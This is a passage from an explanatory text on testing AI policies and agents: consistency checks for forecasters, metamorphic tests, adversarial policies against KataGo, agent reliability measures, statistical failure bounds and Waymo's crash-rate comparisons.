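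Legal decisions lack a known right answer for a different reason, since judges may disagree. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail with the original record but granted it with a worse one, which is hard to defend whatever the right decision was.

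### Forecasts that contradict each other

Forecasts can be checked for consistency before their outcomes are known, which may take years. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but in the 2023 tests, GPT-4's total was off by more than 20 percentage points in 11% of cases. The probability of two events both happening can be calculated starting from either event, and GPT-4's two results differed by more than 4 points in 59% of cases. GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded the same margins in 53% and 69% of cases.

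*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured different kinds of inconsistency on one scale by treating probabilities as prices. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election. A bettor could sell the forecaster a ticket on each party for 60 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if that party wins. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, guaranteeing a profit.

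The researchers' measure is the profit that a bettor could guarantee in a slightly different kind of market. If p is the probability given to an event and q the probability given to its opposite, the profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The measure is zero when p + q = 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failure. A threshold is necessary because a model may give slightly different answers to the same question. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is off by 0.1, but they give 0.057 because errors near 0 or 1 count for more.

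OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this check on 58% of question pairs based on prediction markets. It also failed on 56% of pairs in which the second question only rephrased the first.

Paleka and colleagues then asked whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They used questions with known outcomes and measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The correlations below compare inconsistency with this error, so positive values mean that less consistent forecasters were less accurate:

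| Measure | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks, betting measure | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| All ten checks, statistical measure | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Errors on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Consistency seems to predict accuracy somewhat better than general knowledge does, but the study covered few forecasters, and 0.92 is the highest of many correlations. An evaluator could use these checks to decide which forecaster to examine first, but they are a poor substitute for checking forecasts against actual outcomes.

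The checks also lose value when developers optimise for them. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o mini that adjusted its forecasts to satisfy particular checks. It became more consistent on those, but neither its consistency on the others nor its accuracy reliably improved.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may contradict themselves much less often. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) extends the checks to AI systems that act, comparing what an agent does when it receives two descriptions of the same task. If both descriptions ask for the same meeting, the calendar should end up the same, even if the agent takes different steps or words its reply differently.

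### When an easier situation goes worse

To test a policy this way, an evaluator needs two situations, one provably at least as easy as the other, such as a road and the same road with one car removed, or a delivery and the same delivery with a later deadline. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) showed how to turn such pairs into a test.

Let V(π, s) be the value of policy π starting from situation s, and V*(s) the value of the best policy from there. If situation t is at least as easy as s, then V*(t) ≥ V*(s). Now suppose π does worse in t than in s:

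V(π, t) < V(π, s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ V*(t)

So π is not optimal in t, and its regret there is at least V(π, s) − V(π, t), which the evaluator can prove without calculating V*. Eniser and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the probability of failure.

The check works only if the relation is true, and even a plausible relation may not be. More fuel helps a vehicle unless the extra weight slows it down. In the two-day shop, an extra unit of leftover stock normally helps the owner. But suppose the owner has to pay 9 to dispose of each unsold unit. On the last morning, an owner with one unit expects to make 6.67 − 3 = 3.67 after disposal costs, while an owner with two expects 10 − 9 = 1. Even an optimal policy does worse with more stock, so the check would wrongly flag it as faulty.

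Eniser and colleagues tested learned policies in three simulated games: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. Their program collected varied situations, made harder versions of each by adding cars, raising the ground or roughening the terrain, and looked for cases where the policy did better in the harder version. In the highway game, which was small enough to check exactly, the program found an average of 553 of the 589 situations in which the policy crashed more often than necessary. Just counting crashes would have been misleading, because at least half of the failures in the landing game were unavoidable.

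### How much difference to tolerate

Chance can make a policy look worse in the easier of two situations. Eniser and colleagues estimated each probability of failure from 50 runs. If the true probability is 20% in both situations, the easier one will appear worse about 45% of the time. Their program compared each situation with up to 500 harder ones and reported a fault as soon as a harder one had a lower measured failure rate, so some reports could be due to chance. An evaluator can rerun each reported pair with new random events and require a difference of at least two standard errors, which is 16 percentage points in this example.

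Fixing the random seed is faster because each situation then needs only one run. But a sensible decision can fail under one seed. For example, a shop might sensibly order two units and then have no customers that day. In the landing game, 98% of the faults found with fixed seeds were still faults when the researchers compared failure probabilities.

Checks on imperfect policies also need some tolerance. If a policy's regret is never more than ε, it can do at most ε worse in an easier situation than in a harder one. An evaluator who would accept a regret of ε should therefore ignore violations smaller than ε. *DeepTest* (2017), which tested steering systems on altered road images, based its tolerance on the system's usual error. For example, if the usual error is 3° and the tester allows four times its square, the limit is 6°. Tightening the limit catches more errors but causes more false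 alarms.

Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, automated the search for relations in planning tasks without chance events. Their method also calculates a margin D(s, t), a lower limit on how much cheaper the best plan is from t than from s. If C(π, s) is the cost of the policy's plan from s, the policy is not optimal in t whenever

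C(π, s) − C(π, t) < D(s, t)

The margin D can be negative, so t may be the harder situation. Suppose t has an extra obstacle that costs at most 2 to avoid, so D is −2. If the policy's plan costs 20 without the obstacle and 25 with it, the plan with the obstacle costs at least 3 more than necessary.

The researchers tested learned policies in nine kinds of planning task. They compared each test situation with up to ten altered versions, and also combined a more elaborate form of the comparison with a search for cheaper plans. The table shows the share of situations in which each approach proved the policy's plan faulty, for five of the nine tasks:

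| Task | Altered versions only | Comparisons plus search | Any method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper (moving balls) | 11.0% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Satellite (scheduling observations) | 42.7% | 58.1% | 58.4% |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 25.0% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| Storage (moving crates) | 10.8% | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 1.1% | 5.0% | 5.2% |

A plan counts as faulty here if it has any unnecessary cost, however small. Even allowing for this strict definition, the Gripper results show that a pass can be weak evidence of a faultless plan. About 82% of the situations that passed the comparison with altered versions still had a faulty plan.

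### A perfectly consistent shop

Suppose the owner of the two-day shop never orders anything. With an empty shelf, this policy earns 0, compared with 8.44 for the best policy. But because it is consistently bad everywhere, it passes every check of the form "an easier situation shouldn't go worse". Leftover stock raises its profit, and an extra day or a higher selling price never lowers it.

A relation with a margin detects the problem. An owner with an empty shelf could buy two units for 8 and be in the same position as an owner who started with two. The best value with an empty shelf must therefore be at least the best value with two units, minus 8. An owner who starts with two units and never orders expects to earn 15.56, so an empty shelf should be worth at least 7.56. The policy earns 0 from an empty shelf, so its regret there is at least 7.56.

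An owner who orders one unit whenever the shelf is empty and nothing otherwise violates the same relation. This policy earns 16.44 with two leftover units and 6.67 with none, so its regret is at least 16.44 − 8 − 6.67 = 1.78 (calculated from unrounded values). This lower bound equals the policy's exact regret.

But no valid relation can detect a policy that is optimal for the wrong environment. The best policy for the busy street passes every check in a simulator of that street, yet has a regret of 1.15 per run on the quiet street.

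### Searching for failures

Severe failures may be so rare that random tests miss them. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), by Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues, describes a way to search for them and applies it to an aircraft collision avoidance system. A learning algorithm controls the chance events in a simulator, such as another pilot's manoeuvres, and gets a reward for causing a failure. Each event with probability p also adds ln p to the algorithm's score. Since ln p is more negative for less likely events, the algorithm looks for the most probable sequence that ends in failure.

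Such a search shows how a system can fail, but the failure may have been unavoidable. If another policy survives the same events, the failure was avoidable, at least in hindsight.

If the task has an opponent, the evaluator can train one to find the policy's weaknesses. The opponent's winnings give a lower limit on the policy's exploitability. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Their opponent, or *adversary*, played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's neural network to predict replies, but couldn't see the network's weights.

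The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early by passing. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. After the researchers added a rule against premature passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation, that got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. The new adversary won 97% of games against the original KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the adversary won 36 of 50 games.

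The adversary was weak enough to lose to human amateurs, and it beat KataGo only because it had found a particular blind spot. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until late in the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The drop that followed is also a failure of consistency, because a correct estimate already allows for the opponent's best reply, so no move by the opponent can make it fall.

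One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. KataGo had been in wide public use since 2019, and the researchers knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before. KataGo's years of success against ordinary opponents had therefore provided little evidence about how it would handle these positions.

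### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a new version that looked ahead only briefly. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version at a much stronger setting.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. In these results, the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move:

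| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions with rings, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The figures don't rank the defences reliably, because some adversaries had more training than others. But the defences had some effect. After nine rounds, one new adversary won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, and only 4% when it examined 4,096. Training against a known attack also worked well and took little compute, but small changes to the ring, which a person could easily handle, were enough to defeat the program again. An evaluator should therefore test a repair with new attacks as well as replaying the failures that led to it.

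KataGo shows that a system can be far stronger than people on average and still fail badly in situations that amateurs handle. It doesn't show how common this is, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The risk also depends on whether anyone has a reason to look for the system's blind spots. Suppliers who profit from a delivery system's mistakes may look for them, whereas disruptions caused by weather aren't aimed at the system's weaknesses.

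### Choosing useful relations

A good way to design such a check is to start with a mistake that would be expensive or dangerous. For a system that adjusts insulin, an evaluator could take a patient's record and lower only the latest blood sugar reading. The recommended dose should not rise, since extra insulin could push the patient's blood sugar dangerously low. Doctors should confirm this relation and look for exceptions before the test, because it is too easy to explain away a violation afterwards.

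Small changes usually make better tests than large ones because, as Eniser and colleagues point out, even a poor policy will rarely do worse when the situation is much easier. The evaluator can search for the records in which a small change has the worst effect, as Fluri and colleagues did with chess positions.

The checks need testing on policies with known faults. A system that gives every patient the same dose would pass the insulin check, so the evaluator should add another check, such as requiring the dose to rise when blood sugar is much higher. Planted faults can also expose errors in the testing software. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) re-examined a well-known program for finding failures in policies and found severe bugs in its original code.

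Finally, the evaluator should keep some relations secret from the developer. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large contradictions between its answers to the two fell from 11% to 3% of cases. But large differences between its answers to rephrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17%, and an evaluator who checked only opposites would have missed this increase.

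## Measuring reliability and rare failures

A search like the one that beat KataGo shows that a system has a weakness, but not how often it matters in ordinary use. An evaluator also needs to know how often the system fails, whether its failures are predictable, and how much damage they do, most of which an average success rate doesn't measure.

### Two agents that succeed half the time

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks many times, and both succeed half the time. Agent A always solves the same 50 tasks and always fails the other 50. Agent B has a 50% chance of success on every task. A manager who knows this can give A its 50 tasks and assign the rest to staff, but somebody has to check every result from B.

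Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measures that separate such agents. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, and found four recurring dimensions of reliability. These are the main formulas, each giving a score from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Question | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | average over tasks of (2p − 1)² |
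| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | accuracy in changed conditions / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | How much harm does it do? | 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation |

Here p is the share of repeated runs on a task that succeed, c is the agent's stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A violation means breaking a rule, such as changing a booking without permission. The full consistency score also compares the agent's actions and its use of time and money across runs.

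For agent A, p is always 0 or 1, so its outcome consistency is 1. For agent B, p is 0.5 on every task, so its consistency is 0. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

Running each task only a few times inflates the score. With K runs per task, the expected score is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. With the five runs that Rabanser and colleagues used, agent B would score about 0.2. Replacing the measured score C with 1 − (1 − C) × K/(K − 1) removes this bias.

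The measure also depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues wanted to keep the two separate. An agent with an average accuracy of 90% can't score below 0.64, because it can't have a 50% chance of success on most tasks. Evaluators should therefore be careful when comparing the consistency of agents with very different success rates.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research and file-handling tasks, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers repeated each task, reworded the instructions, renamed or reformatted data, and made some of the agents' software tools fail.

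Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, much less than accuracy did. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to attempt a task, which makes their runs vary more. Agents usually chose similar types of action each time but took them in a different order.

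Most models handled failing tools and reformatted data well, but some did noticeably worse when the wording of a request changed. That would be a serious problem in customer service, where people phrase the same request in different ways. Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

These results come from one software setup per benchmark, and a language model judged the safety violations. The researchers also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers where possible, so agents in normal use may be less consistent.

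Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues based their main results on the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks clearly improved the predictability scores. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that correctly solves a task and says it is confident is marked wrong and so looks overconfident.

### What an average score hides

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. An agent that scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 gets the same 0.7 as one that scores 0.7 on all three. But the first agent's low robustness might make it unusable in a company whose data formats change every month. The right weights depend on the use, and sometimes a dimension shouldn't count at all. For example, consistency shouldn't count for a brainstorming tool, because one that always suggests the same ideas isn't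 much help.

The researchers leave safety out of the average because good scores elsewhere could hide rare disasters. But the safety score is itself an average, in which each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that makes a minor mistake in 4% of tasks. An evaluator should report the rate of severe violations separately and set a limit for it.

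A more basic objection is that models will become reliable as they improve, without separate work on reliability, since an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfect agent would be consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. While agents remain imperfect, two with the same accuracy can be as different as A and B.

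### How success rates compound

High success rates on single steps can give low success rates on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 independent steps without an error in about 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰). To do so in 90% of runs, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs has a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row, but an over 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Developers sometimes report the chance of at least one success, which suits a programmer who can test eight attempts and keep one that works. The chance of succeeding every time is more useful to a business that needs every run to work, especially since the same model can earn millions in one CEO-Bench run and go bankrupt in another.

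These calculations assume that successes are independent, which is often false. Agents A and B have the same average success rate, but A succeeds eight times in a row on 50% of tasks and B on 0.4%. When tasks differ in difficulty, raising the average success rate to the eighth power underestimates the chance of eight straight successes. The evaluator should instead run each task eight times and count how often all eight runs succeed.

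Steps within a run can also depend on one another, so a 99% success rate per step does not determine how many 100-step runs are free of errors. The share could be as high as 99% if the errors all fall in the same few runs, for instance because one mistake leads to many more, or zero if every run contains exactly one error. Agents can also correct mistakes. An agent that notices and repairs half its errors would finish 61% of 100-step runs successfully, assuming independence.

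A backup agent is less useful when it tends to fail on the same tasks as the first agent. Suppose an agent misses 10% of faults and a second agent with the same miss rate checks its work. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% of faults, but if they miss the same faults, the figure stays at 10%. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. They advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that the components fail independently. An evaluator can get that evidence by running both agents on the same tasks and counting how often both fail.

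### Setting a limit on the failure rate

A system that completes 100 runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate of 1%, because a system with that rate has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. The evaluator therefore needs an upper limit on the failure rate as well as the observed rate of zero.

The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, gives such a limit. If the system failed k times in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

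P(k or fewer failures in n runs, given p) = 0.05

With no failures, this becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 100 runs without a failure, the limit is about 3%, and getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. Each failure raises the limit:

| Failures seen | Approximate 95% upper limit | Limit after 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.30% |
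| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.47% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.63% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1.05% |

A system's true failure rate may exceed the permitted maximum even when the observed rate is below it. In the invented declaration for an insulin system, dangerously low blood sugar occurred in 8 of 2,000 simulated stays, or 0.4%, against a permitted 0.5%. The upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence, is 0.72%. To show at the same confidence level that the true rate was below 0.5%, the developer would need about 14,000 stays with the same observed rate.

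The evaluator must also choose the number of runs in advance. To show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, an evaluator needs 45 runs with no failures or 77 runs with one failure. Suppose the evaluator plans for 45 runs, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 77. A system with a true failure rate of 5% would have a 14.5% chance of passing instead of the intended 10%, and further extensions would raise that chance more.

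Testing several conditions causes a similar problem. If nine independent tests each have a 10% chance of giving a limit that is too low, the chance that at least one does is 61%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error among the tests, so each of the nine gets 1.1%. The chance of any error is then at most 10%, even if the tests aren't independent, but the limit for every condition is higher.

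### Certificates for policies from an outside supplier

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) turns these bounds into an acceptance test for a buyer who can only send situations to a supplier's policy and see which actions it chooses. A run counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a limit on unsafe behaviour. Both criteria are needed because a robot could pass a safety test by doing nothing, or reach its goal by driving through hazards.

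The researchers trained 12 policies for three simulated robots and ran each 10,000 times under every condition. A policy passed if the upper limit on its failure rate was at most 5%, with 90% confidence across nine conditions. The table shows four of the policies in the condition without added noise. All four used the same basic learning algorithm, some with a penalty for unsafe behaviour during training.

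| Robot and training | Missed goal | Too much unsafe behaviour | Either failure | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, with penalty | 0.81% | 0.00% | 0.81% | 1.04% | Pass |
| Point-shaped, with penalty | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | Pass |
| Car, with penalty | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | Fail |
| Car, without penalty | 0.00% | 19.70% | 19.70% | 20.63% | Fail |

The car trained without the penalty reached its goal every time, so an evaluator who checked only that would have called it perfect. The car trained with the penalty came close to passing. Its observed failure rate was below 5%, and it would have passed without the correction for nine conditions, with an upper limit of about 4.9%. It failed because there were too few runs to show that its true failure rate was below 5%. About 16,000 runs with the same observed failure rate would have been enough.

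The passes hold only for the conditions tested. The point-shaped robot still passed when GS and colleagues added noise to its actions. But when they added noise to its observations, at 5% of each measurement's range, its failure rate rose from 2.9% to 38.9%. They didn't test smaller amounts of observation noise, so the results don't show where between 0% and 5% the policy stops being acceptable. The statistical guarantee covers only the individual points they tested, although they describe the tested region as the policy's safe operating domain.

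The upper limit also depends on how the buyer defines unsafe. In tests with small, bounded disturbances, the point-shaped robot's upper limit averaged 3.3%. Cutting the permitted amount of unsafe behaviour by three-quarters raised that average to 47.5%.

The binomial bound requires independent runs under the same conditions, which the researchers achieved by resetting the simulator and drawing new random events each time. Independence would be harder to achieve with a fleet of real robots, because one icy morning could make several fail together. The researchers trained only one policy with each algorithm for each robot, so the results describe these 12 policies and may not hold for others trained in the same way.

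A valid bound can also be too loose to be useful. CORE-RL uses a different formula to calculate a minimum average reward. The point-shaped robot earned 21.7 on average, but its guaranteed minimum was −278. The formula depends on the range of possible rewards, and judging by the published figures, the researchers allowed for a range of 20,000.

### How many miles are enough?

Because road deaths are so rare, it takes an enormous amount of driving to measure how often they happen. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95%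 confidence. The rule of three gives the same result: 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million.

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has nearly covered that distance. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. But RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports one in September 2025. A motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, fell into the road, and died after a hit-and-run driver struck him. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, whoever was at fault. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths.

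Less severe outcomes require much less driving to test. The table gives the distance a car would need to drive without any such event to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was below the human rate. The first two rates are for human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates, and the third is RAND's national figure.

| Outcome | Human rate | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million miles |
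| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million miles |
| Death | 0.0109 per million miles | 275 million miles |

### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Over the 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 expected from human drivers. Waymo's own researchers built this comparison. They published the method in several papers, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, and the company releases the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The main steps are:

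1. Count the driverless crashes in which anyone was injured, using the reports that US law requires from Waymo. Fault doesn't matter.
2. Collect police-reported crashes and total mileage for human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways.
3. Increase the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.
4. Give more weight to the human crash rates in the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

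The researchers also count each vehicle involved in a crash, rather than each crash. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. A Waymo that hits a human driver after 100 miles has the same record, but it would look twice as bad if it were compared with one crash in 200 miles.

Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%. The 32% estimate is national and may not fit every city, but the human benchmark would have to be 5.6 times too high to account for the whole difference. Crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82%, a comparison that doesn't use the adjustment.

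The number of crashes is large enough to compare the main types separately:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
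| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Follow-on from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

All these differences are statistically significant. There were too few crashes in which an airbag opened to show a difference in head-on collisions (13 expected, 9 observed) or follow-on crashes (30 expected, 19 observed). The results exclude freeways, where Waymo has suspended driverless rides.

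An outside study, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the overall finding. IIHS, a road safety institute funded by US insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. To account for crashes that human drivers don't report, it removed the Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver probably wouldn't have reported, instead of adding unreported human crashes. It found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

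For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68%. This figure is based on 64 Waymo crashes, so its 95% interval is roughly 59% to 75%, accounting only for chance. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. IIHS had to rely on mileage data that Waymo provided voluntarily. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

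Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a common criticism, that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. The difference in accidents might come largely from automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on today's roads. It also points to its study with the insurer Swiss Re, which covered insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than human drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the difference, at least in insurance claims. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

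### When the software keeps changing

Waymo combines all its driverless miles, although it has changed its software many times. The total measures how its service has performed so far, but a buyer or regulator may care more about the current version. If earlier versions had an injury crash rate of 0.67 and a new version drove the last 20 million miles with twice that rate, the overall reduction would only fall from 82% to 81%.

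Waymo says that dividing the miles among versions would leave too little data for each, and that it assesses every new version separately before release. Whether there is too little data depends on the type of crash. At the current rate, 20 million miles would produce about 13 injury crashes, enough for evaluators to notice a doubling of the rate fairly often. But Waymo's published rates imply only about three crashes with serious injuries in all 271.3 million miles, so evaluators could hardly detect a doubling of that rate over 20 million miles.

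Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, data or tools change. Strictly applied, this would mean discarding all earlier evidence after every update, which seems excessive for a small correction to a map. A reasonable compromise is to report common outcomes for the latest version alone, combine versions for rare outcomes, and state which versions the combined figure covers.

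The statistics can also be misleading if failures come in clusters. The usual intervals for crash rates assume that crashes happen independently and at a constant rate. Pan and colleagues checked a similar assumption with older Californian data on disengagements (when a test car leaves autonomous mode). Waymo's monthly counts from 2017 to 2019 varied about twice as much as the assumption allows. The disengagement rate seemed to be falling, but after accounting for the extra variation, the researchers could no longer distinguish the trend from chance.

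If the crash data were equally uneven, Waymo's intervals would be about 40% wider. The overall reduction, which is based on about 180 crashes, would still hold, but the reductions for rarer crash types might not.

### Systems that estimate their own chance of success

A failure does less harm if the system warns its users in time. An agent might report that it has a 60% chance of completing a delivery, so that someone can decide whether to let it try. Two properties determine how useful such estimates are. *Calibration* means that the stated chances match the actual success rates, so tasks given an 80% chance succeed 80% of the time. *Discrimination* means that the agent gives higher chances to the tasks it will complete than to those it will fail.

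An agent can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. If it succeeds at 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but that number doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to check. An agent that states 99% before every success and 98% before every failure has perfect discrimination but very poor calibration. The predictability formula combines the two properties and gives the first agent 0.79. An agent that succeeds at 95% of tasks and always states 95% would score 0.95 with no discrimination, so an evaluator should report calibration and discrimination separately.

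The practical value of stated confidence comes mainly from discrimination, which is how well it separates the tasks an agent would complete from those it would fail. Suppose an agent would fail 20 of 100 tasks, and a company gives the 25 tasks with the lowest stated confidence to its staff. If those 25 include 15 of the tasks the agent would fail, it succeeds at 93% of the rest. If its confidence is unrelated to its results, it succeeds at about 80%.

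After each agent finished a task, Rabanser and colleagues asked it how confident it was. Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Models may therefore have learned roughly how often they succeed without learning to recognise their failures. These confidence scores also come too late to prevent mistakes made during the task, such as refunding the wrong customer.

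In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) propose assessments that an agent can make before it starts a task. Their example is a delivery vehicle that has to reach its destination without being caught by a pursuer. The vehicle uses its model of the world to simulate many journeys, then compares the range of results with a standard its user has set. The range is more informative than an average, because two routes with the same average time can have very different risks of capture.

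Such a prediction is reliable only if the model behind it is accurate. If the owner of the two-day shop mistakes the quiet street for the busy one and follows the optimal policy for the busy street, they would predict an 11% chance of losing money, when the true chance is 49%. Israelsen and colleagues therefore add four more indicators, which cover whether the agent's model matches reality, whether its planning method is good enough, whether it has understood what the user wants, and how it has done on similar tasks before.

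So far, they have worked out detailed calculations only for the predicted results and the quality of the planning. The check on the model is probably the most important one still missing, because a system with a wrong model can be confident and wrong in every run. Until such checks exist, an evaluator can compare the system's predictions with its results in conditions its developer didn't choose.

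## Trials in live use and monitoring as conditions change

Live use tests a policy in conditions its developer didn't choose, on people who can respond to it. It also puts those people at risk, so evaluators usually approach it in steps. They then have to keep measuring the policy's performance after the trial, because a policy that passed can get worse without anyone changing it.

### Six steps from records to routine use

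Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, sets out six stages for systems that learn how to treat patients, send them messages or allocate hospital resources:

| Stage | Question | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem as stated match the real decision? | Actions, outcomes and firm limits that doctors accept |
| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | Checks on overlap, hidden causes and timing |
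| Estimation | Does the policy seem better than current practice? | An estimated value and its uncertainty |
| Stress testing | Does the policy survive plausible changes? | The conditions in which it stops being acceptable |
| Prospective study | Does using the system help? | Effects on real patients and staff |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, and rules for reacting to changes |

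An evaluator can complete the first four stages without letting the system affect anyone. These stages can rule out a bad policy with little effort, but they can't show what busy staff will do with the system's advice. A doctor may accept, change, delay or ignore a recommendation, so patients' treatment follows a joint policy of the system and the staff. This joint policy can be better than either alone if doctors mostly overrule the system's mistakes, but the benefit can disappear if they mostly overrule its good advice.

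Zhao recommends going through the fifth stage gradually, from silent running to advice in limited cases and then to a controlled trial. The right pace depends on how much harm a mistake can do and whether staff can reverse it. A hospital can start randomising reminder messages early, but it needs more evidence before randomising drug doses.

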